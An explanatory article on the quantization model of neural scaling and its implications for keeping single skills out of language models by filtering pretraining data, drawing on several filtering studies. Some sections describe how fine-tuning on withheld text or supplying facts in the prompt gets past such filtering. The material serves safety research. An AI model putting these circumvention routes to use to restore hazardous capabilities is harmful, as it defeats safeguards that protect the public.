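# What the quantization model of neural scaling implies for adding or removing single skills

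## The model and its assumptions

The quantization model of neural scaling is a theory of how neural networks improve as they get larger and train on more data. Under the theory, a network's abilities consist of many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta. The network has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns quanta roughly in order of how often the training data require them. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) took the term "quanta" from physics, where Max Planck assumed in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. In machine learning, "quantization" more commonly means storing a network's numbers at low precision, which is unrelated.

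The theory bears on whether a developer could give a language model (a network trained to predict the next word of a text) the skills it wants and leave out a dangerous one. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has been trying something similar with hacking. While training Claude Opus 4.7, it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, according to a company blog post that ITPro quotes. It deliberately withheld cyber-focused training from the later Claude Opus 5, but the model's cyber performance rose anyway. Quartz (2026) reports that Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time in Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz tests, which involve hunting for bugs in software. Mythos 5, another Anthropic model that the company rates as much stronger at hacking than its other recent models, found them 80% of the time. But Opus 5 turned its findings into working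 exploits on only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

Two pairs of numbers are not enough to show whether withholding the training caused the gap in exploits. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the safety report that accompanies a model), Anthropic says that whatever cyber skill the model has most likely comes from general capabilities, not targeted training. Still, the ability to find bugs seems to have grown with general ability while the ability to exploit them lagged, and a theory of skills should explain how that can happen. The developer's aim is selective exclusion, which means keeping one skill out of a model, or removing it, while leaving the others as they were.

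### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Training adjusts a network's parameters, or weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to lower its loss. Loss measures how badly the network predicts. For a language model, it is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was one half, about 10 bits if it was one in a thousand, and zero if it was 1. The test loss is the average over a large body of text that the network did not train on.

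Many studies have found that test loss falls as a power law in the size of the network and in the amount of data. This means the loss is proportional to either quantity raised to a fixed exponent, so each doubling of that quantity multiplies the loss by the same factor. The exponents for language models are small. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 in the number of parameters for EleutherAI's Pythia models, leaving out the largest because it did not fit the curve. With that exponent, doubling the parameters cuts the loss by 5 to 6%, and halving the loss takes a network about 4,200 times as large.

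Particular abilities can behave quite differently from the average. Researchers use the term emergent for abilities that small models lack and larger ones gain fairly abruptly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that these jumps are an artefact of the measures researchers chose. Michaud, in a 2023 talk also titled *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, granted that the matter was "slightly controversial now". The theory takes both the smooth average and the sudden abilities at face value, and is meant to explain how one network can show both.

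The quantization model explains smooth loss curves as the average of many abrupt changes. If a network gains its skills abruptly, each at a different point and each affecting a small part of the text, the average loss over all text will look smooth. Similarly, the share of households with a telephone grew smoothly over decades, although each household got its first telephone all at once.

### The three hypotheses

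Averaging alone does not produce a power law, however. For that, Michaud and colleagues need three conjectures, which together they call the Quantization Hypothesis:

1. Many natural prediction problems break down into a list of separate computations, pieces of knowledge or skills. A network has either learned one of these quanta or has not, and which ones it has learned determines its performance.
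2. Some quanta lower the loss more than others, which puts them in a natural order. A network under optimal training learns them in that order, and scaling it up means learning more of them.
3. The frequencies with which prediction calls on the quanta follow a power law.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" defines a quantum as an "indivisible computational module" that, for example, retrieves a fact or carries out an algorithm. A network needs some procedure for addition to continue the text "2534 + 7261 =", since memorising every possible sum would be far too inefficient. Another candidate quantum, found by examining a small language model, is the skill of continuing a numerical sequence.

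The second hypothesis is that a well-trained network learns quanta in order of how much they reduce loss, an order the paper calls the Q Sequence. Such a network has learned the first n quanta in the sequence, with no gaps, so n describes it completely, and two networks with the same n have the same skills. If the data stay the same, a bigger budget only adds the next quanta in the sequence, so a developer can't use it to choose individual skills.

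The third hypothesis puts numbers on the list. Write p_k for the use frequency of the quantum at rank k, meaning the share of training examples (for a language model, tokens) on which that quantum helps prediction. Then

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive number that sets how fast use frequency falls with rank. The term ζ(α+1) is simply the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all ranks, and dividing by it makes the shares add up to 1. Word frequencies have roughly this shape, which goes by the name of Zipf's law. With α equal to 1, the first quantum serves 61% of all examples, the second 15%, the third just under 7% and the tenth 0.6%.

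### From quanta to loss

To derive the scaling law, suppose that the network has a loss of b on an example while it lacks the quantum that the example requires, and a smaller loss of a once it has that quantum. Suppose also that a and b are the same for every quantum.

A network with the first n quanta then incurs a on every example that calls for one of quanta 1 to n, and b on all the others. Its mean loss is a times the share of examples served plus b times the share not served. Because the two shares add up to 1, this equals a flat loss of a on everything plus a surcharge of (b − a) on the unserved examples:

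L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + p_(n+3) + …)

Only the size of the tail in the second bracket is still missing. The terms in it are small and change slowly, so their sum is close to the area under the curve k^(−(α+1)) from n onwards, divided by ζ(α+1). That area is n^(−α)/α. Substituting it gives

L_n ≈ L_∞ + C × n^(−α), where L_∞ = a and C = (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1))

L_∞ is the loss of a network that has learned every quantum, and C is a constant. The loss above L_∞ is a power law in n, with the same exponent α that governs the use frequencies. When α is 1, a network that has learned ten quanta lacks the one it needs on 5.8% of examples, and a network that has learned twenty lacks it on 3.0%. Doubling n therefore roughly halves the loss above L_∞, consistent with the formula.

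When α is small, the distribution of quanta has a very long tail, and almost every quantum a network learns late is rare. If the Pythia exponent of 0.083 were the true α, the most common quantum would help on only about 8% of tokens, and a network that had learned the first million quanta would still lack the one it needed on about 30% of tokens. These figures are again calculated from the formula.

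Assuming the same a and b for all quanta is convenient but not essential. Michaud and colleagues also work out a case in which a network that lacks a quantum falls back on the token's overall frequency, so lacking a rarer quantum raises the loss more on the tokens that need it. The loss still approximately follows a power law, with a logarithmic correction that bends it slightly. If instead every quantum multiplies the probability of the right token by the same factor, the power law is exact. When a and b are the same for all quanta, the most useful quantum is the most frequent one. When the gain differs between quanta, as in the fallback case, a skill's place in the Q Sequence depends on how often it helps multiplied by how much it helps.

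The assumption that each example depends on only one quantum matters far more for adding and removing skills. The shares p_k add up to 1, and the sum counts each example once, under its quantum. Michaud and colleagues call such predictions monogenic, by analogy with genetic traits determined by a single gene, and call predictions that depend on several quanta polygenic. The derivation also assumes that quanta are independent, so that frequency alone determines when a network learns each one, and learning one neither unlocks another nor makes it more valuable. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that most tokens in natural language seem polygenic, and that a hierarchy of dependencies among quanta might be a better picture.

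### What parameters and data buy

Developers choose the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computing time, which only indirectly determine the number of quanta a model learns, n. The theory therefore needs a rule that turns each of these resources into a value of n.

The number of parameters limits how many quanta a network can hold. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, m, then a network with N parameters has room for n = N/m quanta. A network twice as large therefore holds twice as many quanta, however rare the additional ones are. Putting n = N/m into the loss formula gives a loss above the floor proportional to N^(−α), so the exponent for parameters is α itself.

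For data the rule is a threshold, written τ (tau). A network learns a quantum only if the training set contains at least τ examples that use it. A training set of D examples contains about D × p_k uses of quantum k. Going down the list, the expected number of uses shrinks until it reaches the threshold, and the last quantum learned is the one for which

D × p_n = τ

Since p_n is proportional to n^(−(α+1)), this gives n proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)) and a loss above the floor proportional to D^(−α/(α+1)). The data exponent, α/(α+1), is always smaller than α. With α equal to 1, quadrupling the data doubles the number of quanta and halves the excess loss, as does doubling the parameters. For an individual skill, if the threshold were 1,000 examples, for illustration, a quantum that helps on one token in a million would need a training set of a billion tokens.

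The threshold argument applies when training goes through a fixed dataset many times. Large language models are often trained on most of their text only once, so the number of training steps is the limit. For this case, Michaud and colleagues assume that the steps needed to learn a quantum are inversely proportional to its use frequency, because rarely used quanta receive weaker corrections. This gives the same exponent, α/(α+1), for scaling with steps.

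These exponents agree only partly with measurement. Michaud and colleagues compared parameter and data exponents from earlier scaling studies and judged the results too messy to support or contradict the theory. *Physics of Skill Learning (2025)* finds that the quantization model predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. It also proposes a rival, the Domino model, in which the two exponents are equal. It considers this closer to published results but does not claim that the model fully describes scaling.

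Another weak point is how the two limits combine. In the original version, parameters and data each cap the number of quanta separately, and the lower cap applies. In practice, larger networks also learn more efficiently from the same data, and a developer can trade some of one resource for the other, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) rederives the law for training that repeats a limited corpus, assuming that further passes over the same text create no new rare skills. It then lets capacity and unique data jointly limit the number of quanta, so the benefit of a larger network depends on the amount of unique text. The number of learned quanta, a hidden quantity, still determines the loss.

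### A dataset built to fit

To test whether real networks can behave like this, Michaud and colleagues used an artificial dataset they call multitask sparse parity. The parity of a set of bits is 0 if an even number of them are 1, and 1 if an odd number are. In a sparse parity problem, the network has to compute the parity of a few particular bits in a long string, and to learn from examples which bits those are.

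The multitask version combines 500 such problems in one dataset. Each input has 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on, followed by 100 task bits. The control bit that is on selects the subtask. Control bit 17, for example, might select the task bits at positions 4, 31 and 88. If those bits are 1, 0 and 1, their sum is even and the answer is 0. A different control bit could give a different answer for the same 100 task bits, because it would select another set of three positions. Each subtask needs its own computation, and each input needs only one of these computations. In the theory's terms, all examples are monogenic and all quanta independent by construction. Parity also leaves little room for partial success, since any two of the three bits carry no information about the answer.

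The control bits follow Zipf's law with α equal to 0.4. By calculation, the most common subtask makes up about 35% of the inputs and the rarest about one in 17,000. The training sets ranged from 10,000 to 5 million examples, so the rarest subtask would appear less than once on average in the smallest set and nearly 300 times in the largest. The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons.

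On any single subtask, the loss stayed on a plateau for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times for different subtasks, roughly in order of frequency, and the mean loss over all 500 fell smoothly. Networks with more neurons or more training data solved more subtasks, and each subtask had a scale below which networks of the same kind failed it and above which they solved it. Results for network size were noisier than for data, possibly because the random starting values of the weights influence which subtasks a network learns, so even in this setting the order of learning is only a tendency.

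The exponents matched the theory less well than the overall picture did. For training steps, the theory gives 0.29 at this α, but the measured value was about 0.45. Rare subtasks took fewer steps than expected, because the time to learn a subtask was proportional to its frequency to the power −0.81, whereas the theory assumes −1. Using −0.81 in the derivation gives a calculated exponent of about 0.35, which explains some of the difference. The experiment also had only 500 subtasks, while the theory assumes infinitely many, and this may explain more. The data exponent was also too high at small α. Michaud and colleagues suspect this is because they stopped each run when the mean test loss was lowest, which excluded subtasks the network would have learned later. When they counted those subtasks too, the number learned grew with data approximately as the threshold argument requires. The exponent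 for network size was below α when α was small and above it when α was large.

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) proves scaling laws for the same toy problem, multitask sparse parity, in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The exponent for training time is α/(α+1), as in the quantization model. So the mechanism works for data with the right structure. This doesn't show that ordinary text has that structure, and the evidence from real language models is mixed.

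### An older result with the same exponent

Hutter (2021) anticipated the part of the theory that concerns data. In *Learning Curve Theory*, he looked for the simplest learner whose error falls as a power law with an arbitrary exponent. Ordinary statistical models with a finite number of parameters have exponents of 1/2 or 1, while large networks have exponents below 1/2. Hutter conjectured that these smaller exponents come from data of unbounded complexity.

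His learner is a lookup table. Each example consists of one feature from an infinite list, and the feature determines the correct label. The table returns the correct label only if the feature appeared in training. A feature that occurs with probability θ is absent from D training examples with probability (1 − θ)^D, so the expected error is the sum of θ(1 − θ)^D over all features. When m features are equally common, the error falls exponentially, as e^(−D/m). When the frequencies follow Zipf's law with exponent α+1, the error falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

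This is the data exponent of the quantization model, and Hutter's feature behaves like a quantum with a threshold of one example. Michaud and colleagues call his work arguably the closest to theirs. They add a treatment of parameters, an application to real networks, and a threshold well above one, which makes the curve less noisy. Hutter had found that single learning curves get relatively noisier as data grow, so a smooth curve requires averaging over many runs. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) starts from Hutter's formula to study data with more internal structure. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), a survey, presents the two theories as the same result under different names.

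The agreement makes the exponent more trustworthy, since the arithmetic does not depend on any detail of neural networks. It also makes a power law in the loss weak evidence for quanta, because a lookup table on Zipf-distributed data produces one too. Stronger evidence has to come from something other than the shape of the average loss curve. Michaud and colleagues concede that it might be simpler to treat the scaling of language models as a smooth process than to suppose many hidden discrete steps.

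### The four assumptions

Anyone who wants to use the theory to add one skill to a language model, or to keep one out, relies on four assumptions:

1. One quantum per task. The derivation files every example under a single quantum. If a dangerous task draws on several, a developer has to ask which of them to block, and whether the others already suffice for part of the task.
2. Independence. Use frequency alone decides when a network learns a quantum. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the hypothesis for typically treating skills as independent, additive contributions and leaving their dependencies largely unexplored. If some quanta are prerequisites of others, extra examples of a skill may do nothing until the groundwork is there.
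3. A separate place in the weights. The definition of a quantum as a module, and the capacity argument with its fixed number of parameters per quantum, both suggest that each skill occupies its own part of the network. The loss formula works without this assumption, but cutting a skill cleanly out of a trained network does not.
4. Discreteness. A network has either learned a quantum or not, with nothing in between. Michaud and colleagues name as "probably our riskiest assumption" the idea that this holds for everything a network learns. If learning is gradual, the threshold τ does not mark a point below which a skill is absent, and a model trained on fewer examples of it would have a weaker version of the skill.

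## Removing a skill by withholding its data

The most direct way to keep a skill out of a language model is to leave the text that teaches it out of the training set. Developers call this pretraining filtering. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. In the best case, where all four assumptions hold, developers can use simple arithmetic to work out what happens to the missing skill and to the others, and how much text they have to remove. Several teams have trained language models on filtered text, and their results partly match the arithmetic.

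### Deleting one quantum

Michaud and colleagues represent a network as a string of bits, one for each quantum in the Q Sequence, with a 1 if the network has learned that quantum and a 0 if it hasn't. Normally the string is an unbroken run of ones followed by zeros. Withholding all examples of quantum 50 puts a zero inside the run of ones. The other quanta keep their order, because quantum 49 is still needed more often than quantum 51 in the remaining data.

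Suppose α is 0.4, as in the sparse parity experiment, but the list of quanta is infinite. Suppose also that the loss on an example is zero if the network has learned the quantum it needs, and 1 bit otherwise. A network with the first 100 quanta would then have a mean loss of about 0.127 bits, all of it from examples that need quantum 101 or later. Quantum 50 is needed for 0.135% of examples, so without it the mean loss would rise by 0.00135 bits, or about 1%.

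Whether the network learns another quantum in place of the withheld one depends on whether its size or its data is the limit. If size is the limit, the deletion frees room for quantum 101. That quantum helps on only 0.05% of examples and recovers 0.0005 bits, which leaves a net increase in loss of about 0.0008 bits. If data is the limit, quantum 101 still has too few examples to be learned. Replacing the withheld text with other text hardly helps, since it adds only 0.135% more examples of everything else.

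Losing quantum 50 therefore raises the average loss about as much as losing the last two or three quanta in the sequence. The ratio does not depend on the 1-bit figure, because if a missing quantum added 10 bits to the loss instead, the mean loss and the increase would both be ten times as large.

The effect stays small even when many quanta are missing. Suppose a network can never learn one quantum in every M, namely those at ranks M, 2M, 3M and so on. The use frequency at rank jM is M^(−(α+1)) times the use frequency at rank j. Since the frequencies over all j add up to 1, the missing quanta together serve a share M^(−(α+1)) of all examples. Beyond rank n, the network lacks the usual tail, of which one quantum in M already counts among the missing. Its loss is therefore approximately

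L = a + (b − a) × M^(−(α+1)) + (1 − 1/M) × C × n^(−α)

The exponent is still α, and the main change is a higher floor. With α at 0.4 and one quantum in a hundred missing, the floor rises by 0.0016 bits. The network would have to learn more than five million quanta before the last term in the formula shrank to that size. (The rise would be larger if one of the missing quanta stood near the top of the list, where each serves many more examples.)

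So leaving out one skill barely lowers a model's average performance. For the same reason, developers can't tell from the average loss whether a filter has worked, so they have to test for the skill itself.

### How much text the filter must remove

A filter rarely catches everything, so a developer needs to know how much can slip through. When data are the limit, the last quantum that a network learns, at rank n, has exactly the threshold number of examples, τ. Because use frequency falls as k^(−(α+1)), the training set contains τ × (n/k)^(α+1) examples of quantum k before filtering. To bring that number below τ, the filter must remove a share of them greater than

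1 − (k/n)^(α+1)

For the network with α equal to 0.4 and 100 quanta, this is 62% for quantum 50. The table gives the calculated share for quanta at four ranks, with the original data and with ten times as much, which would raise n to about 518.

| Rank of the withheld quantum | Share of all examples that use it | Share of those the filter must remove | The same with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
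| 10 | 1.28% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 50 | 0.135% | 62% | 96% |
| 90 | 0.059% | 14% | 91% |
| 200 | 0.019% | none | 74% |

Rare skills near the edge of what a network can learn are easy to keep out by filtering the training data, but common skills are hard to keep out. Every skill gets harder to keep out as the amount of data grows. Quantum 200 needs no filter at first because the network would not have learned it anyway, but with ten times the data the filter has to remove three quarters of that skill's examples.

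The requirement is easier to understand as the number of examples left after filtering than as the percentage removed. Suppose again that the threshold is 1,000 examples and that a skill helps on one token in a million. A training set of a trillion tokens then contains a million uses of the skill. A filter that removes 99.95% of them leaves 500, so the model does not learn the skill. If the developer runs the same filter over ten trillion tokens, 5,000 uses remain and the model learns it.

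A model can learn a skill from small amounts of relevant data left in its training set. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Its training documents were in English, but some contained short French phrases, and researchers could later elicit basic French from it.

Under the theory, a filter with a fixed error rate only delays a skill. If 5% of the examples get through, the model learns the skill once the developer has collected 20 times as much data as it would have needed without the filter. That delay may be long enough for one model, but its successor will need a better filter to keep the skill out.

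A developer usually wants to withhold a whole subject, which under the theory consists of many quanta of different frequencies. Suppose the subject has its own sequence of 100 quanta that an unfiltered network would learn, again with α at 0.4, and the filter removes 95% of the examples of each. The theory predicts that the network still learns about 12 of them, the most common ones. A leaky filter therefore removes the specialist part of a subject and leaves the elementary part.

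The same formula gives the damage when a filter removes harmless text by mistake. A harmless quantum at rank 50 survives unless the filter removes 62% of its examples, but one at rank 99 is lost if the filter removes 1.4%. The rarest quanta the model would have learned are lost first, and general benchmarks seldom test them.

### Why skills in sparse parity hardly interfere

All of this depends on quanta being independent. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, looked at why this should be roughly true in multitask sparse parity. Their solvable model represents each subtask by its own function, which gives the parity on inputs that belong to the subtask and zero on all others. No input involves two of these functions, so the training loss splits into separate terms, one per skill. Let R be the strength of a skill, as a fraction of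 full strength. After training for a time T, in their model,

R(T) = 1 / (1 + c × e^(−2ηS × (d/D) × T))

Here c is a constant set by the skill's initial strength, η is the learning rate, S is the size of the correct output, and d/D is the share of training examples that belong to the skill. The formula depends on the number of examples of other skills only through the total D. If a developer withholds every example of one skill, d is zero and the skill stays at its initial strength throughout training. The other skills follow the same S-shaped curves very slightly faster, because each now has a larger share of the data.

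An ordinary neural network does not start with a separate function for each subtask and has to discover them all with one shared set of weights, so it could easily have behaved differently from the model of Nam and colleagues. To check, they adjusted a single constant of their model to fit a small network trained on one subtask alone. With no further adjustment, the model gave good estimates of when a network trained on five subtasks would learn each of them. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, also learned the subtasks at times that followed the expected power law. So the other subtasks made little difference to the timing.

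They speculate that the skills interfere little because their frequencies differ so much that the network learns them in stages. The weights that serve a frequent skill change much faster than those that serve a rare one, so at any moment the network is mostly learning one skill. If that is right, skills of similar frequency should interfere more.

In the same experiments, the measured threshold for learning a subtask was roughly 800 examples of it. In the solvable model, a skill grows gradually below that number, and the formula implies that 400 examples would give it 29% of its full strength. The real network changed more abruptly and learned less from a handful of examples. Nam and colleagues suggest that it treated the few examples of a rare skill as noise among the examples of more common ones. This would help a developer whose filter lets a few examples through. It would also mean that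 the skills are not completely separate, since the network confuses one with another.

The claim that freed capacity goes to quantum n+1 is weaker, because networks only tend to learn quanta in order. Each subtask took about four hidden neurons, and over many runs some small networks learned a rarer subtask but missed a more common one. A developer who removes one skill from a network with limited capacity can guess which skill will replace it but can't be sure.

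### Three filtering experiments on language models

Ordinary text isn't designed to make skills independent, so only experiments can show whether withholding a skill's data from it removes the skill. Three teams have trained language models from scratch on filtered text and compared them with models trained on the unfiltered text. All three targeted a whole subject area, which is much broader than a single quantum.

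In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the data contained text on weapons of mass destruction. A classifier scored each document for harmfulness, and the team removed documents above a chosen score. They kept the training set the same size by drawing the filtered version from a larger pool. They describe the models only as medium-sized.

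In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), mainly from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, had more resources than most academic studies. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, and tried to remove knowledge that serves as a harmless stand-in for dangerous biology. The stronger of their two filters removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining. The weaker filter sent flagged documents from a later, shorter training phase to a classifier that could let them back in. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

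Rathi and Radford could not afford models large enough to have dangerous skills worth measuring, so they used medicine as a substitute and biology as the related subject the models should retain. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They tested removing whole documents and two ways of filtering single tokens. With loss masking, the model reads a medical token but receives no training signal for predicting it. With token removal, a neutral placeholder also replaces the token, so the model never sees it.

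Removing tokens fits the theory more closely than removing documents. If every token depends on one quantum, deleting only the tokens that depend on quantum 50 does not affect the other quanta. Deleting a document also removes the ordinary words around the target. In tests with models of 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less harm to biology ability than document filtering.

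### Effects on the target and on other skills

Experiments fit well with the theory's prediction that withholding one skill's data should do little damage to others. O'Brien and colleagues found no clear decline on tests of general knowledge, common sense, reading, or school and college biology. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or natural science at the filter setting they chose, though stricter settings began to reduce performance in chemistry and biology. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, token filtering slightly reduced biology scores and left other subjects unchanged.

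These tests would probably miss the kind of damage that the arithmetic implies. If the 8.42% of documents that O'Brien and colleagues removed had contained an ordinary mixture of skills, and α were 0.4, then by calculation the model would have failed to learn the rarest 6% of the skills it would otherwise have learned. A high-school biology test doesn't cover skills that rare. O'Brien and colleagues also say that removing so much text may change a model in ways that standard benchmarks do not detect.

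A model might also need some knowledge of a subject to refuse requests about it. Rathi and Radford checked this by training their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and ordinary questions hardly more often. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only had to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar text, which is easy. It could not reliably tell one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not train it this way to refuse some medical questions and answer others.

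The effect on the target varied much more. Chen and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. Filtering lowered the score from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removes a third of the advantage over guessing. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so the experiment is a weak test. Their results also show that a filter is hard to judge in advance. The classifier with the highest accuracy on their labelled test documents needed too much compute to run on the whole corpus. When they used it as a second check on documents flagged by a classifier that needed less, the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than the unfiltered one. They suggest that the test documents, which language models had written, differed too much from real web text.

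O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger effect. Their filtered models did no better than chance when the team scored each possible answer separately, so that the model could not compare the options. On ordinary multiple choice, the filtered models scored above chance but well below the unfiltered model. Cues in the answer options may explain some of the difference between the two formats. On the original benchmark, always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46% without any knowledge of biology. The team had already removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but other cues may have remained.

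In Rathi and Radford's largest models, filtering lowered scores on two medical exams to about chance. In free-form answers to common health questions, the token-filtered models still produced medical terms but rarely used them correctly, and they were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model.

None of these results shows a threshold directly, because a subject such as medicine contains many skills, and their average would fall smoothly even if each had a sharp threshold. A direct test would vary the number of examples of one narrow skill and look for the point at which the model stops learning it. In the closest experiment, Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabeled a fraction of the tokens, so the filter let through more medical text and removed more harmless text. A few more errors weakened the filter considerably when nearly all the labels were correct, but further errors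 made little difference when many were already wrong. We would expect this pattern if the delay were inversely proportional to the share of medical text that gets through, as in the threshold calculation. Some theories without a threshold would give the same pattern, for instance if each extra example improved the skill a little.

### Larger models

The prediction that filters must become stricter with scale is harder to reconcile with the evidence. Rathi and Radford measured a filter's strength as a slowdown. A slowdown of 10 means that an unfiltered model would need a tenth of the computation to reach the filtered model's medical loss. For their largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal, and both figures grew with model size.

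Under the quantization model, the slowdown from filtering should be the same at every model size. If a tenth of the medical text gets through, a filtered model sees as much medicine as an unfiltered model trained on a tenth of the data. Rathi and Radford scaled model size in step with data, so that unfiltered model would also have a tenth of the parameters and use about a hundredth of the computation, which makes the slowdown about 100. A tenth is a reasonable guess because their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. The measured slowdown for token removal is far above 100.

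The exact figure of 7,000 is less convincing than the trend, which appears for both kinds of filtering. The trained models covered about two orders of magnitude of computation, so a factor of 7,000 must depend on extrapolating the unfiltered curve to models smaller than any of them.

Three effects that the theory does not currently include could explain the mismatch, since each would make a filter stronger than the simple calculation suggests. The tokens that a classifier misses are probably the least medical ones, so the tenth that gets through may teach much less than a tenth of the medicine. A stray medical term is also harder to learn from when placeholders have replaced the words around it. Finally, medical quanta may depend on one another, so that losing the common ones keeps the model from learning the rare ones.

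A fixed filter may not keep a skill out for good, even when the slowdown grows. The slowdown is relative to an unfiltered model of the same size, and both models improve with scale. Rathi and Radford describe the medical loss of filtered models as having a smaller scaling exponent, so it still falls as the models grow, only more slowly. Safety depends on whether a model can do the dangerous thing at all, and a large filtered model may be able to do what a small one cannot. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering could become less effective beyond some size, if very capable models can learn a skill from the few examples that slip through. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and that of O'Brien and colleagues had 6.9 billion, both much smaller than leading commercial models.

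Scale makes filtering easier in one respect. Suppose a crude filter removes 99.9% of the text on a dangerous subject and half the text on a harmless neighbouring one. The threshold calculation implies that doubling the data restores everything lost on the neighbouring subject, while recovering the dangerous one takes a thousand times the data. Rathi and Radford similarly found that, given enough scale, models trained with very aggressive filters came closer to the ideal of performing poorly on medicine and well on everything else. But at any given size, the aggressive filters also made the models worse at everything else, so the developer has to train a larger model to make up the difference.

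### Teaching the skill back, and supplying it in the prompt

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can train it further and may be able to restore a skill the developer left out. This is a particular concern for open-weight models, which the public can download. Methods that suppress a skill after training have usually failed within a few hundred steps of such retraining. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had withheld, and the models still performed well below the unfiltered one. Retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid the suppression methods but restored none of the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

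This is what one would expect if the knowledge was never in the weights. Someone who wants to teach the model a quantum it never learned has to supply the examples, and the attack's 305 million tokens are only about 0.06% of what the model saw in pretraining. The protection therefore works only against attackers who lack data or patience. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many, and that anybody able to run the first hundred could probably run thousands more. They expect finding good text to be harder, and note that the dataset they used for the attack belongs to a benchmark project that cost over $200,000.

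Rathi and Radford measured how much retraining filtered models needed to match the unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model that had learned medicine and then undergone a standard suppression method recovered with a thirteenth of the text that a token-removal model needed, and a third of what a loss-masking model needed. With every method, larger models needed less retraining relative to their original training. Chen and colleagues did not test retraining. How quickly a model can recover also depends on whether it already has the underlying skills, which the section on skills that depend on other skills covers.

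A developer can use the same process. Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and training a copy further on the withheld text for trusted users, such as biologists. They found that most of the slowdown from filtering comes from the early part of training, so restoring the withheld text would take much less compute than training a second model from scratch.

Filtering does little when the withheld facts are in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, because it supplied the missing facts and filtering had not removed the common skill of understanding a passage and finding the answer in it. A model that can search the web would have the same advantage. Combining filtering with a method that disrupts a model's processing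 of the dangerous subject stopped it from using the abstract, but no defence they tried withstood retraining and a helpful passage together. They add that someone who can find the right passage with a search tool could also read it without the model, so the model may add little in that case.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered harmful and toxic text in general, as one part of a broader attempt to make models safe from the start. O'Brien and colleagues tested the resulting models and found that filtering gave no consistent protection against retraining, and that prompts with a few examples could still draw out harmful answers. Their explanation is that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency to be rude or to comply with bad requests needs no special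 knowledge. In the quantization model's terms, a rude sentence mostly uses quanta that a language model also needs for ordinary sentences, so a developer cannot withhold the examples that teach them.

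## Adding a skill before scale would bring it

A developer can also run the filtering arithmetic in reverse to give a model a skill it would not learn at its current scale. Suppose a developer wants a small model to spot errors in a larger model's work, which models of that size usually can't do. Under the theory, this skill has some rank k in the Q Sequence, past n, the rank of the last quantum the model learns. The developer needs to know how many more examples of the skill the model would need to learn it, and what the model would lose in exchange.

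### The multiplication factor

When data are the limit, the training set contains τ × (n/k)^(α+1) examples of quantum k, as in the filtering case, and this is below the threshold τ because k is now larger than n. To reach the threshold, the developer must multiply those examples by

(k/n)^(α+1)

For a skill ten times further along the sequence, the factor is about 12 if α is 0.083, as the loss curve of the Pythia models suggests, and about 25 if α is 0.4, as in the sparse parity experiment. The table gives calculated values for other distances.

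| Distance past the last learned quantum (k/n) | Factor at α = 0.083 | Factor at α = 0.4 | Examples to add at α = 0.4, with a threshold of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 621 |
| 10 | 12 | 25 | 960 |
| 100 | 147 | 631 | 998 |

The factors grow quickly, but the number of examples to add never exceeds the threshold, however rare the skill is. Waiting for scale takes far more data, because the developer has to multiply the whole training set by the same factor. With α at 0.4 and a threshold of 1,000, a network that has learned 100 quanta has trained on about two million examples. To learn quantum 1,000, it needs 960 more examples if they are all of that quantum, or about 47 million more if the developer scales up the whole training set.

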